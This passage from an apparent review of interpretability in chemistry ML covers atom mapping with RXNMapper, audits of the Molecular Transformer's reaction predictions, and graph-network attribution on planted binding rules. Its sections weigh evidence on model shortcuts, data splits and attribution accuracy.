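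The network was trained without atom maps, but choosing which attention head to use required them. The network has 12 layers with eight heads each, so it produces 96 attention maps per reaction. Schwaller and colleagues compared the resulting atom maps with reference maps for 996 reactions, produced by NameRXN, a commercial program that relies on human-written rules. The best combination was head 6 in layer 11 with a multiplier of 90. The 996 labelled reactions are few compared with the 2.8 million used in training, and they could not have put the pattern into the head. So the patents do contain much of the information, but someone with only the patents would not have known which head to trust. Thorstenson's choice of ten protein heads also needed labelled data.

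For the main test, they used 49,000 other reactions with NameRXN maps, and RXNMapper agreed with 96.8% of them. They then checked the 1,551 disagreements by hand:

| Verdict on the disagreement | Reactions |
|---|---|
| RXNMapper wrong | 284 |
| Both maps equivalent | 415 |
| RXNMapper better than the reference | 436 |
| Reaction itself questionable | 369 |
| Key reagents missing from the record | 47 |

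After removing the questionable reactions and counting equivalent maps as correct, they reported an accuracy of 99.4%. An earlier version of the paper, *Unsupervised Attention-Guided Atom-Mapping* (Schwaller, Hoover and colleagues, 2020), breaks this down by reaction type. Accuracy was lowest, at 94.7%, for reactions that form rings containing an element other than carbon.

### An error that the model shared with its reference

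Checking only the reactions where the model and the reference disagree misses any mistakes they share. Chen and colleagues found many such mistakes while developing LocalMapper, a rival network that works on graphs of atoms and bonds and learns from maps drawn by chemists. To keep the work manageable, they labelled 200 reactions at a time. After each round they trained the model and chose the next 200 from reactions where its answer implied a reaction rule that no chemist had yet confirmed. After five rounds they had labelled 1,000 reactions, or 2% of USPTO-50K, the patent collection that Schwaller and colleagues had used for their tests.

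LocalMapper scored lower than RXNMapper against the NameRXN maps, with 91.5% correct compared with 98.1%. Chen and colleagues then hand-checked a random sample of 3,000 reactions on which both models were confident, and judged all of LocalMapper's maps correct. In 6.6% of the sample, an ester reacted with water, and both RXNMapper and the NameRXN maps wrongly traced an oxygen in the product to the ester instead of the water in every one of these reactions. After correcting these errors, they estimated that LocalMapper was 98.5% correct and RXNMapper 96.2%.

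These estimates are rough because Chen and colleagues applied the result of the hand check to all of each model's confident answers (97% of LocalMapper's answers but only 31% of RXNMapper's) and scored the rest against the faulty reference. They were also judging their own model. But the chemistry of the ester reaction is not in doubt, and it accounts for most of the difference, since 81.7% of the 3,308 confident LocalMapper answers that contradicted the reference were for reactions of this type.

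It is less clear why RXNMapper made the same mistake as a program whose maps it had never trained on. The cause may be the selection step, which favoured the head and multiplier that agreed best with NameRXN, or the multiplier itself, as in the invented example above. Nobody has yet separated their effects. The mistake would not affect the work of Pajak and colleagues, who follow only carbon, but a program that learns synthesis rules from these maps would learn that the wrong bond breaks.

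### The re-validation of October 2026

Schwaller and Reymond, both from the original team, worked with Grandjean, Raffaud and colleagues to thoroughly re-examine the method in *RXNMapper-v2* (2026). They started with the reference maps. Chen and colleagues had already removed 31 of the 1,000 reactions in the validation set, the part of USPTO-50K reserved for choosing a head. Grandjean and colleagues examined reactions where RXNMapper and LocalMapper disagreed and found about 100 more that were clearly unreliable as references. Some had typing errors, some had wrong maps, and some had several plausible maps. In one reaction, an oxygen in the product could have come from any of three places.

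They replaced this set with reactions from Pistachio, a commercial collection, taking up to ten from each of its 2,460 reaction classes. They set aside 4,533 of these for choosing a head and 16,248 for testing. Then they trained two new networks with the original design, again without showing them any atom maps. They trained RXNMapper-v2 on the patent reactions and RXNMapper-P on all 15 million reactions in Pistachio. They saved each network at 150 checkpoints during training and tried every head in the last three layers at each one. With eight heads per layer, this gave 3,600 candidates per network, and they used the 4,533 labelled reactions to choose among them.

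Grandjean and colleagues also changed the scoring. Many molecules are symmetrical, such as isopropyl alcohol, which has two identical CH₃ groups. A map that swaps these groups describes the same reaction, but a program that compares maps as text may mark it wrong. They instead converted each mapped reaction into a graph and tested whether the two graphs being compared had the same structure. On the Pistachio test, this change alone shifted the original RXNMapper's measured accuracy by 4.92 percentage points.

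The table gives the share of reactions mapped correctly under the graph comparison. It excludes reference mappings with missing or duplicated atom numbers or similar faults. The golden dataset is a public collection that chemists mapped by hand, and the reactions in the last row come from drug research at AstraZeneca.

| Test | RXNMapper (2021) | LocalMapper | RXNMapper-v2 | RXNMapper-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
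| Golden dataset (1,758 reactions) | 86.42% | 89.02% | 89.12% | 88.23% |
| Pistachio (13,862 reactions) | 85.10% | 80.59% | 87.25% | 87.96% |
| AstraZeneca (103,286 reactions) | 96.79% | 94.13% | 97.34% | 97.35% |

The new versions beat the old one on all three tests, but by at most 2.86 points, less than the effect of the scoring method. Grandjean and colleagues conclude that choosing the head carefully matters more than training on a new collection. This is plausible, since training on the much larger Pistachio collection instead of the patents raised the score by only 0.71 points on Pistachio and lowered it by 0.89 on the golden dataset. But RXNMapper-v2 differs from the original in both its training run and its choice of head, so comparing the two does not show how much the choice of head contributed.

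LocalMapper's results are harder to interpret. It practically ties with RXNMapper-v2 on the golden dataset, where it is about two reactions behind, but it trails by almost seven points on Pistachio. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that LocalMapper does worse there because it learned mainly from US patents, while Pistachio covers more kinds of chemistry. The labels could also contribute to the gap. NextMove, the company that makes NameRXN, supplied the maps for both Pistachio and the AstraZeneca reactions. If those maps still contain mistakes like the one with esters, some of LocalMapper's correct answers are marked wrong. The filter for missing or duplicated numbers would not catch a complete map that is wrong. The golden dataset is therefore the fairest of the three tests for comparing the two methods.

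### Reactions that every model missed

All four models failed on 824 of the Pistachio reactions, about half of the 1,669 that the best model, RXNMapper-P, got wrong. Some of these may be faults in the reference, but in the examples they examined, Grandjean and colleagues also found many Cope rearrangements that several or all of the models got wrong. In a Cope rearrangement, a chain of six carbons with a double bond at each end breaks in the middle, its two ends join, and both double bonds shift. The product can look like the starting molecule with one group moved, and the models typically mapped it that way.

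This suggests that the models match atoms mainly by their surroundings. That works for most reactions, because most atoms keep their surroundings, but it fails when the carbon skeleton reorganises. Schwaller and colleagues had presented RXNMapper's mapping of a Claisen rearrangement, a close relative of the Cope, as a sign of how well it handles such reactions. The mapping was correct, but a few impressive examples are weak evidence about the whole family of reactions.

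Matching atoms by their surroundings is still an achievement for a network trained without atom maps. When Zou and colleagues ran several programs on the full golden dataset of 1,851 reactions, RXNMapper mapped 83.58% correctly, compared with 55.65% for the Reaction Decoder Tool, which looks for the fewest bond changes, and 37.39% for Indigo, an older rule-based program. However, in the 2020 version of their paper, Schwaller and colleagues reported that Mappet, a program with many expert-written rules, slightly outperformed RXNMapper on 201 mechanistically complex reactions. The evidence supports the claim that the attention head has learned a good general way to match atoms, but the phrase "grammar of organic chemistry" is too strong if it implies knowledge of mechanisms.

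For some reactions, it may be wrong to expect a single map. Zou and colleagues' own program, MAPPA, uses no training data and returns a set of possible maps. For about a third of the golden reactions, it found more than one pattern of bond changes that tied for the fewest changes. The set included the reference map for 99.03% of reactions, but this figure can't be compared with RXNMapper's accuracy, because someone still has to choose one map from MAPPA's set.

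### Maps that become training data

Other researchers now use these maps as data. In *SynTemp*, Phan, Weinbauer and colleagues (2025) show one reaction for which RXNMapper, LocalMapper and a third learned mapper give three different answers. They therefore extract rules only where several programs agree. This gives 99.5% accuracy but maps only 71.23% of the reactions, and it can't catch a mistake that all the programs share.

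*AutoTemplate* (2024) reports that RXNMapper makes more errors at the reaction centre, the atoms whose bonds change, and makes them even in reactions that chemists find fairly simple. Errors there do the most harm because synthesis rules describe the reaction centre. *AutoTemplate* corrects some of them by comparing rules from similar reactions and keeping the one with fewer bond changes. That would not help with the ester reaction, where the wrong map can have fewer bond changes than the right one.

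Some reaction predictors trained on the same patents need no atom maps, but others depend on them. *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (2026) describes a model that follows electrons from starting materials to products. Its developers found the maps supplied with their patent collection noisy and sometimes inconsistent, so they discarded them and remapped every reaction with RXNMapper. If RXNMapper assigns an oxygen to the wrong molecule, the new model is trained to treat that assignment as correct.

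## Reaction prediction: right products for the wrong reasons

An atom mapper is given both sides of a reaction, while a reaction predictor is given only the starting materials and has to work out the product. *Molecular Transformer* (Schwaller, Laino and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a translation problem. Its model, which has the same name, takes the SMILES strings of the starting materials and reagents (helper substances such as solvents and catalysts) and generates the SMILES string of the product one symbol at a time. It uses no atom maps or hand-written rules.

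The dataset contained about 479,000 reactions from US patents, with 40,000 held back for testing. The model's first choice matched the recorded product in 90.4% of the test reactions, which beat every earlier method. The inputs for that test marked which substances were reagents, and marking them requires knowing the product. Without the marks, the model scored 88.6%. On 80 reactions that 12 chemists had also tried to predict, the model scored 87.5% and the best chemist scored 76.5%.

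Schwaller and colleagues also reported that the model correctly predicts regioselectivity, meaning which of several possible positions in a molecule will react. They had some evidence that it had learned basic chemical constraints, because its accuracy did not change when they prevented it from writing any element missing from the starting materials. It had already learned not to turn fluorine into bromine, for example. But a high score doesn't show how a model chooses between two positions that could both react. Alpha Lee, one of the model's developers, and two colleagues later investigated whether the model reached the right products for the right reasons, in *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* (Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee, 2021).

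### Explaining a choice between two products

Kovács and colleagues used integrated gradients, the attribution method that adds up gradients on the way from a reference input to the real one. Applied to a single product, it would have been of little use. Nearly every atom in the starting materials affects the probability of the product, because a product with one carbon missing is simply wrong. They therefore chose reactions with two plausible products and attributed the difference between their probabilities:

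D(x) = P(correct product | x) − P(alternative product | x)

Here x is the input. Atoms that matter equally to both products should largely cancel out, leaving the parts of the input that favour one product over the other. Parts with a positive score favour the correct product, and parts with a negative score favour the alternative.

Their reference input was a row of full stops as long as the real input. In SMILES, a full stop only separates one molecule from the next. They added up the scores within each ring, branch and reagent, and compared each total with an even share. For example, if D is 0.30 and the input has 30 symbols, an even share is 0.01 per symbol, so a group of three symbols has to score well above 0.03 to count as important.

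They then checked each interpretation. If the product was right but the scores made no chemical sense, they designed new molecules on which the model should fail. If the product was wrong, they looked for the cause in the training data. They averaged the internal vectors that the model computes for a reaction into one vector, then looked up the training reactions with the nearest vectors.

### Epoxidation and Diels-Alder reactions

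An epoxidation adds an oxygen atom across a carbon-carbon double bond, forming a three-membered ring. If a molecule has two such double bonds, the one with more carbon groups attached usually reacts faster because it is richer in electrons. In the example that Kovács and colleagues chose, the model picked the correct double bond, and the two methyl groups responsible for the preference had clearly positive scores. But the model gave the correct product a probability of 0.43, only 0.025 more than the alternative, and the scores on the rest of the molecule were hard to interpret.

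Kovács and colleagues tested the model on two more epoxidations from the literature, and it got both right. One closely resembled the first example. The other was harder, because it used a reagent that appears only 14 times in the training data, compared with 2,052 times for the usual one, and because the preference depended on an ester group that draws electrons away from one of the double bonds. They concluded that the model was right for the right reason. The evidence is fairly thin, since a model that picked a double bond at random would get both right a quarter of the time. A more direct test would be to move the methyl groups to the other double bond and see whether the prediction moves with them.

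The Diels-Alder reaction joins a molecule with two neighbouring double bonds to another with one, forming a six-membered ring. Chemists use it widely, but the model predicted a plainly wrong product for a typical example and gave both realistic products a probability of zero. The nearest training reaction was a faulty record, and the next two were of a different type. Kovács and colleagues then searched the whole patent collection and found seven Diels-Alder reactions.

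A later experiment supports their explanation that the model had too few examples. In *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models closely related to the Molecular Transformer on patents up to different years, using the same number of reactions each time. They tested the models on the Buchwald-Hartwig reaction, first reported in 1994. The model trained on patents up to 1996 had one example in its training data and got 5.2% right. Models with later cut-offs had many more examples and got over 60% right.

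### Friedel-Crafts acylation

A Friedel-Crafts acylation replaces a hydrogen on an aromatic ring with an acyl group, a carbon chain that attaches through a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. If a benzene ring already has one group on it, the acyl group can go next to that group (ortho), one position further along (meta) or directly opposite (para). The group already there largely determines the position, so chemists call it a directing group. For example, fluorine favours para and a nitro group favours meta.

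Kovács and colleagues took a patented reaction in which a ring with a fluorine gives the para product in 90% yield. The model correctly predicted para, but the fluorine had a very low score and the reagent a much higher one. If the model was not using the fluorine, replacing it should not change the prediction. They replaced it with several groups that direct to meta, and the model still predicted para.

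The explanation was useful because the scores implied something testable about molecules that nobody had yet tried on the model. If the model had switched to meta, Kovács and colleagues would have had to give up their reading. The test also doesn't depend on the row of full stops or any other detail of integrated gradients, because it only compares the model's predictions for different molecules.

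On the new molecules, however, the scores did not correlate with the groups' directing effects. In one case, an amide group's score correctly favoured meta although the model predicted para. So the researchers used the attribution to decide what to investigate, but the evidence that the model ignores directing groups comes from the swaps.

The probable cause is that para products outnumber meta products in the patents. A model that always answered para would be right for 98% of the training examples of this reaction. Part of this imbalance is real chemistry, because strong meta-directing groups such as nitro also make the ring so unreactive that the reaction often fails. But the patent data contain no failed reactions, so the model has no examples of these failures to learn from.

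### Training sets with a known imbalance

To test whether the imbalance could cause this behaviour, Kovács and colleagues generated artificial Friedel-Crafts reactions from simple rules and trained the Molecular Transformer on three versions:

- The balanced set had 3,100 para and 3,100 meta reactions. The model soon predicted para and meta equally often on a test set with 177 of each.
- The 90:10 set had 2,790 para and 310 meta reactions. The model predicted para too often, though less so with longer training.
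- The third set had 3,000 para and 30 meta reactions, about 99:1, which is closest to the patents. The model never learned to predict meta.

The balanced result suggests that the network's design is not the obstacle. The evidence would be stronger if Kovács and colleagues had reported how many predictions were correct instead of the shares of para and meta, because a model that picked between them at random would also produce equal shares.

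In the third set, meta reactions were a much smaller share of the total, but there were also only 30 of them, built from three different rings instead of ten. The model may have failed because para was so common or because 30 examples were too few, as with the seven Diels-Alder reactions. Training on 30 para and 30 meta reactions would help separate these explanations. Either would account for the errors on real molecules, but discarding para reactions to rebalance the data would help only if the imbalance itself is the problem.

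### Near-copies in the test set

Kovács and colleagues found that the way researchers usually divide the data partly explains how a model can fail in these ways and still reach 90% accuracy. Chemists who develop a drug make long series of similar molecules, and a random split puts some of each series in the training set and some in the test set.

The study used Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of small fragments two products share divided by the number that appear in either. If two molecules have 30 fragments each and share 20, their similarity is 20/40, or 0.5. After a random 50:50 split, 78% of test reactions had a product with a similarity above 0.5 to some training product. The share was 93% for a threshold of 0.4 and 57% for 0.6. Reactions with similar products often also had similar starting materials and involved nearly the same chemical change.

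Kovács and colleagues then built new splits by moving every test reaction whose product was too similar to one in the training set into that set. They retrained the Molecular Transformer and WLDN5, a model that edits graphs of atoms and bonds instead of translating text. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct.

| Test set | Molecular Transformer | WLDN5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original random split | 90.4% | 85.6% |
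| No product with similarity above 0.6 to a training product | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| No product with similarity above 0.4 to a training product | 74.6% | 69.3% |

Both models lost about 16 points in total, so the problem isn't specific to models that read SMILES. Near-copies may not explain the whole drop, because the new test sets also contained more reaction types (about 4,900 distinct patterns instead of 3,000). However, every pattern also appeared in training.

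The new splits remove only one kind of shortcut. They keep roughly the same mix of reaction types, so para products presumably still dominate the Friedel-Crafts reactions in the test set, and a model that ignores directing groups would lose little accuracy. Kovács and colleagues found that weakness only by changing the molecules.

### What newer models changed

Later studies have repeated the finding about data splits. Bradshaw and colleagues used Pistachio, a commercial reaction collection, with the same number of training reactions for each split. Their model scored 65% on a random split, 58% when they kept each patent's reactions on one side of the split, and 55% when they kept each author's reactions on one side. They also found that the model could generalize to closely related reactions. When they removed one subtype of the Suzuki coupling, a common way to join two carbon atoms, accuracy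 on that subtype fell by less than ten points, apparently because other Suzuki couplings remained in the training data.

The 2026 paper on the electron-following model that relied on RXNMapper's maps, *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation*, describes another shortcut. When a molecule in a patent has several alcohol groups and all but one carry a protecting group, a model can predict where the reaction will happen by finding the unprotected one. On the standard patent test, the new model and most of its rivals had the right product among their top five predictions at least 93% of the time. But on a test set of unusually heavy products, the Molecular Transformer's accuracy fell steeply as the products got heavier, while the new model and another that edits the starting molecules stayed stable. This suggests that some of the Molecular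 Transformer's errors come from having to write out a large molecule from scratch rather than from failing to learn how the reaction works.

Regioselectivity is still a weak point. Sabanza Gil, Bran and colleagues (*Holistic chemical evaluation reveals pitfalls in reaction prediction models*, 2023) retrained the Molecular Transformer on about 2.2 million reactions from journals and patents. It scored 71.9% overall and 64.4% on reactions where more than one position could react. They also show a Friedel-Crafts acylation that it predicts correctly and a rival model gets wrong. But they picked it from reactions on which the Molecular Transformer did better, and the model had also been right about the ring with the fluorine.

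Models that work backwards from a product to possible starting materials have similar problems. *Quantifying the failure modes of current one-step retrosynthesis models* (Tran, Roh and Coley, 2026) tested five of them and found that their first suggestions tend to change fewer atoms and rings than the recorded reactions do, even though the training data contained complex reactions in similar proportions. *SureRoute* (2026) describes a target molecule for which seven specialised models and the general model Claude Opus 4.8 all made the same flawed first suggestion, which was to start from a ring with two chlorine atoms that would react mainly at the wrong one. This is a single case, and SureRoute's developers use it to demonstrate their own checking software.

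Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Steering Beyond Endpoint Alignment in Chemical Reaction Models*, cite the 2021 audit and test an explanation by intervening inside a model. Their model turns a molecule into internal vectors, shifts them, and decodes the result into a prediction. They had trained it to shift the vectors towards those of the correct answer, but when it worked backwards from products, its accuracy depended mainly on the rest of the shift. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to about 10% when they kept only the part of the shift towards the correct answer, and was 63.0% when they kept only the rest. They acknowledge that the size of this gap depends partly on the direction they chose as a reference.

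Kovács and colleagues suggested building more physical knowledge into the models. Some specialised tools already do this for reactions on aromatic rings. The review *Computational tools for the prediction of site- and regioselectivity of organic reactions* describes RegioSQM, which calculates how readily each position on a ring would accept a proton and predicts that bromine will attach where a proton would attach most readily. Its predictions were right for 93% of 535 published reactions. Such calculations also have limits, and the review cites an earlier comparison in which acylations were harder to predict than reactions that attach bromine or other halogens.

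In November 2026, Cao, Luo and Coley described a general model with more chemistry built in, in *Mechanism-Level Chemical Reaction Simulation with Electron Bookkeeping Transformer*. They trained a transformer to move individual electrons, so that it can't create or lose atoms. Given an aromatic ring with three positions where bromine could plausibly attach, it predicted the one favoured in experiments. Cao and colleagues say this could mean that the model uses the directing effects of the other groups on the ring, but they present the result as an illustration, not a benchmark. One could test this by replacing those groups and seeing whether the predicted position changes. The Molecular Transformer's first Friedel-Crafts prediction was also correct, and only replacing groups revealed the problem.

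## Drug binding: invented rules and real proteins

Chemists already knew how directing groups behave, so Kovács and colleagues could show that the Molecular Transformer ignored them. Drug researchers often lack that kind of knowledge. Most drugs work as ligands, which are molecules that attach to a protein. A model can learn from laboratory measurements which molecules bind to a protein, and a heat map can shade the atoms that influenced each prediction. But researchers can't check the heat map unless they know which atoms hold the molecule in place.

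McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* by inventing the binding rules themselves. Their networks are old now, but the design is still the clearest of its kind. Auditors of language models use a similar design when they plant a hidden behaviour in a model and test whether someone else can find it.

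### Sixteen invented rules

McCloskey and colleagues wrote 16 rules, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine", each using up to four of ten common chemical groups. They applied each rule to real molecules from Zinc, a public database, and labelled those that obeyed it as binders. No protein was involved, so the labels contained no experimental error and the researchers knew exactly which atoms were responsible for "binding".

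They also tried to remove the obvious shortcuts. For a rule about two groups, A and B, they used equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only A, only B, and neither. Each combination had 1,200 molecules, with about 10% held back for testing. They trained two kinds of network that work on graphs of atoms, a graph convolution network and a message-passing network. Both classified the test molecules almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every rule except one, on which the message-passing network scored 0.94.

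McCloskey and colleagues used integrated gradients to see which atoms the networks relied on, with a blank molecule as the reference input. They included the blank molecule in training and labelled it a binder half of the time, so that its predicted score would be 0.5, meaning complete uncertainty. An atom's attribution score is then its share of the prediction's shift from 0.5.

### Attribution AUC

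The attribution AUC, used to score the heat maps, is an AUROC calculated over the atoms of one molecule, with the atoms in the rule's groups as the positives.

Fluoroacetone, written CC(=O)CF, has five atoms other than hydrogen. The rule "fluoride and carbonyl" covers the fluorine and the carbon and oxygen of the carbonyl group (C=O), but not the CH₃ and CH₂ carbons. As an invented example, the attribution scores might be 0.40 for the oxygen, 0.25 for the fluorine, 0.20 for the CH₂ carbon, 0.10 for the carbonyl carbon and 0.05 for the CH₃ carbon. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a rule atom with an atom outside the rule. The rule atom scores higher in every pair except one, because the carbonyl carbon scores below the CH₂ carbon. The attribution AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

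If a rule requires a group to be absent, that group's atoms should have negative scores, so McCloskey and colleagues reverse the signs before ranking. If a molecule has several correct answers, such as two phenyl groups that would each satisfy the rule, they count the answer that fits the scores best. This is fair to the model, but random scores could therefore average somewhat above 0.5.

The table shows six of the 16 rules. In each cell, the first number is for the graph convolution network and the second for the message-passing network. To make the "altered molecules", McCloskey and colleagues added or removed an atom or bond in nearly every chemically possible way, up to twice per molecule, which made the test set about 5,000 times larger.

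| Rule | AUROC, test molecules | AUROC, altered molecules | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| No primary amine | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.995 / 0.944 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.995 / 0.999 | 0.77 / 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl (rule 9) | 0.995 / 0.990 | 0.992 / 0.915 | 0.70 / 0.60 |
| Fluoride, unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol (rule 12) | 0.999 / 0.940 | 0.947 / 0.869 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
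| Unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, but no ether | 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.975 / 0.812 | 0.76 / 0.62 |

Rules about a single group gave nearly perfect heat maps. The maps generally got worse as the rules got longer, although accuracy on the ordinary test molecules hardly changed. On rule 9, the graph convolution network had an AUROC of 0.995 but an attribution AUC of 0.70.

### A bad explanation or a badly trained model

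An accurate model can have a low attribution AUC for two reasons. It may have learned a shortcut, which the heat map correctly shows, or it may have learned the rule while the attribution method highlights the wrong atoms. To tell these apart, McCloskey and colleagues looked for correctly classified molecules whose heat maps highlighted the wrong atoms. They changed those atoms by hand without breaking the rule and ran the model again. A model that relied only on the rule would have given the same answer.

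One molecule that obeyed rule 9 had a predicted score of 0.97, but its heat map highlighted several ring atoms irrelevant to the rule. McCloskey and colleagues changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away from them. The new molecule still had an amine, an ether and a phenyl group, but its score fell to 0.20, so the model classed it as a non-binder. For rule 12, they changed a wrongly highlighted carbonyl's double bond to a single bond, and the score fell from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one such failure for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high, and concluded that the models had not learned those rules.

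These failures are good evidence that the models had learned shortcuts and that the heat maps helped to find them. However, shortcuts may not explain the whole drop in attribution AUC. With the rule "fluoride and carbonyl", the message-passing network had an attribution AUC of only 0.61, but it scored 0.999 on roughly two million altered molecules, so it had learned something very close to the rule.

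The networks also receive information about pairs of atoms, and some of the misplaced scores may arise because McCloskey and colleagues split each pair's score evenly between its two atoms. If a pair matters because one of its atoms is a fluorine, the other atom still gets half the credit. The table also contains the opposite case, "no primary amine", where the same network had a perfect attribution AUC but fell to 0.944 on the altered molecules.

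### A rule for a real receptor

McCloskey and colleagues suggested using invented labels to check real datasets. A researcher who suspects that certain groups cause binding can relabel the molecules in a dataset according to that hypothesis, train a model on the new labels, and see whether the heat maps highlight those groups. If they don't, the dataset probably contains shortcuts that would also mislead a model trained on the real measurements.

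They tried this on a collection of molecules for ADRB2, a receptor that many asthma drugs act on. They hypothesized that binding needs a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a positively charged nitrogen. Under this hypothesis, 934 molecules were binders and 14,290 were non-binders. The graph convolution network classified the test molecules perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than random.

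The heat maps consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen, which explains how the attribution AUC can be so low. The rule covers nine atoms: six in the ring, two in the chain and the nitrogen. If the nitrogen outranks every atom outside the rule and the other eight outrank none of them, the AUC is 1/9, or about 0.11. McCloskey and colleagues then altered a binder so that it broke the rule, and its score fell only from 0.999 to 0.995. Presumably few molecules in the collection had the charged nitrogen without the other parts, so the network could fit the labels without learning the rest. These results show that a network can reach perfect accuracy on this collection after learning only a small part of the rule. They don't show how drugs bind to ADRB2, because the labels came from a hypothesis.

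Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, planted rules for another kind of model, one that represents a molecule by the fragments it contains. When they added non-binders whose fragments matched those of the binders, the attributions missed fewer of the fragments that mattered. The attributions also picked out fragments that didn't matter, mostly because certain fragments tend to occur together in real molecules. This may also be why balancing did not fully protect McCloskey and colleagues' networks. They balanced the groups named in each rule, but a molecule contains many other fragments.

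### Attention weights on planted rules

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, used four of these rules and some other tasks to compare attention weights with attribution methods. They tested four network designs, including the graph attention network, in which each atom uses attention to weigh the information from its neighbours. They trained many versions of each design and scored the heat maps of the most accurate tenth, all of which had a predictive performance above 95%.

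Integrated gradients and class activation maps matched the planted answers best. Class activation maps work for networks that add up their final atom vectors and multiply the sum by a set of weights to get the prediction. Multiplying each atom's vector by the same weights gives that atom's share of the prediction. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues report that attention weights "performed poorly", but caution that they tried only one way of turning attention into atom scores, averaging the weights on each bond and giving half to each of its atoms. Most attribution methods also did worse on the graph attention network than on the other designs, so the network itself may partly explain the poor result.

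The conversion could also be a cause, because it favours atoms with many bonds. Each atom's weights on its neighbours add up to 1, so an atom with three neighbours receives weight from three atoms, and an atom at the end of a chain from only one. If every atom in fluoroacetone divides its attention equally among its neighbours, the carbonyl carbon scores 1.75, the CH₂ carbon 1.17, the fluorine 0.75, and the oxygen and the CH₃ carbon 0.67 each. The most strongly shaded atom is part of the rule, and the attribution AUC is 0.58 (counting a tie as half), although the attention contains no chemistry.

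Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also planted a shortcut. They trained networks to detect one chemical group, but let a second group accompany it in a growing share of the training molecules. As that share rose, the networks got better at detecting the two groups together, although this was not their task. Integrated gradients and class activation maps were the most consistent in shading both groups as the share rose. A chemist who knew only the original task would have called these maps wrong, but they accurately reflected what the model had learned.

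In *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*, Lamens and Bajorath (2026) still list high variance and limited correlation with other methods as the drawbacks of attention weights. They also note that explanations of models in this field often have no ground truth, which is normal outside datasets with planted rules.

### Contacts with the protein or memories of ligands

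Models trained on real measurements can use very simple shortcuts. Heavier molecules tend to bind more strongly, and in *PlayMolecule Glimpse* (2022) the developers of an earlier model of affinity (binding strength) acknowledged that it might just be relying on this. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* (2023) cites several studies in which models given both the ligand and the protein distinguished binders from non-binders using the ligand alone.

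Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath tested graph networks that predict affinity from a diagram of the contacts between ligand and protein. The University of Bonn's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the networks mostly memorized known data and learned little about specific interactions. Such a network can predict that a new ligand will bind strongly because the ligand resembles a strong binder in the training data, even if the two would make quite different contacts. However, two of the networks clearly tended to learn more interactions as the compounds' potency rose, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Research Sheds Light on How AI Predicts Compound Potency in Drug Development*.

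Roth and Bajorath (2025), in *Unraveling learning characteristics of transformer models for molecular design*, asked a similar question about a transformer that reads a protein's sequence and writes SMILES strings of molecules that should bind to it. They trained it on pairs from a collection of 1,419 proteins and 100,626 compounds, then counted how many known ligands it reproduced exactly for proteins it had not seen. They did not use attention maps. Instead, they changed the data and the input:

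- When they split the proteins at random, the model reproduced an average of two known ligands per protein in 2,500 attempts. When they kept whole protein families out of training, it reproduced almost none.
- Of the ligands it reproduced, 96% had appeared in training with a different protein. For five proteins, Roth and Bajorath retrained the model after removing this overlap, and it no longer reproduced any ligand exactly.
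- They scrambled growing parts of the protein sequence, starting from either end or at random positions. The number of reproduced ligands fell at about the same rate each time. With 150 to 200 residues scrambled, the model could still produce up to half of them.
- They masked known binding sites or the short sequences typical of a protein family. In nine of 12 tests, this made no significant difference compared with changing the same number of residues elsewhere.

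In one of the remaining three tests, masking increased the number of reproduced ligands. The other two involved the same kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules). Scrambling its binding site reduced the number more than scrambling other residues did (p = 0.0055), but replacing the site with a neutral amino acid had no such effect. With 12 tests, one p-value this low is weak evidence that the model uses the site.

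Changing a few residues in a binding site can stop a real protein from binding a drug, so a model that had learned how binding works should be much more sensitive to changes there than elsewhere. Roth and Bajorath conclude that this model associates similar sequences with similar compounds. Their scrambling and masking tests covered only four proteins, and they say that their findings may not apply to other uses of transformers in chemistry. In the University of Bonn's *AI in the natural sciences* (2025), Bajorath says that current AI models "understand essentially nothing about chemistry", which is a much broader claim than these experiments support.

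### Four methods and the atoms that touch the protein

Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*. They trained graph networks to predict how strongly drugs bind to kinases and to G-protein-coupled receptors, the family that includes ADRB2. They then applied four attribution methods and selected the atoms that all four scored in the top half of each drug's atoms. They located these atoms in measured structures of 759 kinase complexes and 161 receptor complexes.

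Among kinase ligand atoms within 2 ångströms of the protein, all four methods had chosen 76%. The share was 15% within 3 ångströms and 13% within 4. For the receptors, the shares were 33%, 15% and 11%. Mahindran and colleagues conclude that the shared atoms are highly enriched for direct contact with the protein. (Their abstract could also be read to mean that 76% of the chosen atoms lie within 2 ångströms, but that share could not fall as the distance limit grows.)

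Judging these numbers requires knowing how often all four methods choose an atom, wherever it is, and the reported overlap gives a rough estimate. On average, the atoms chosen by all four methods made up 15% of the atoms chosen by at least one method for kinases, and 16% for receptors. Since each method chooses half of a ligand's atoms, those chosen by all four must make up 10% to 15% of a kinase ligand and 10% to 16% of a receptor ligand.

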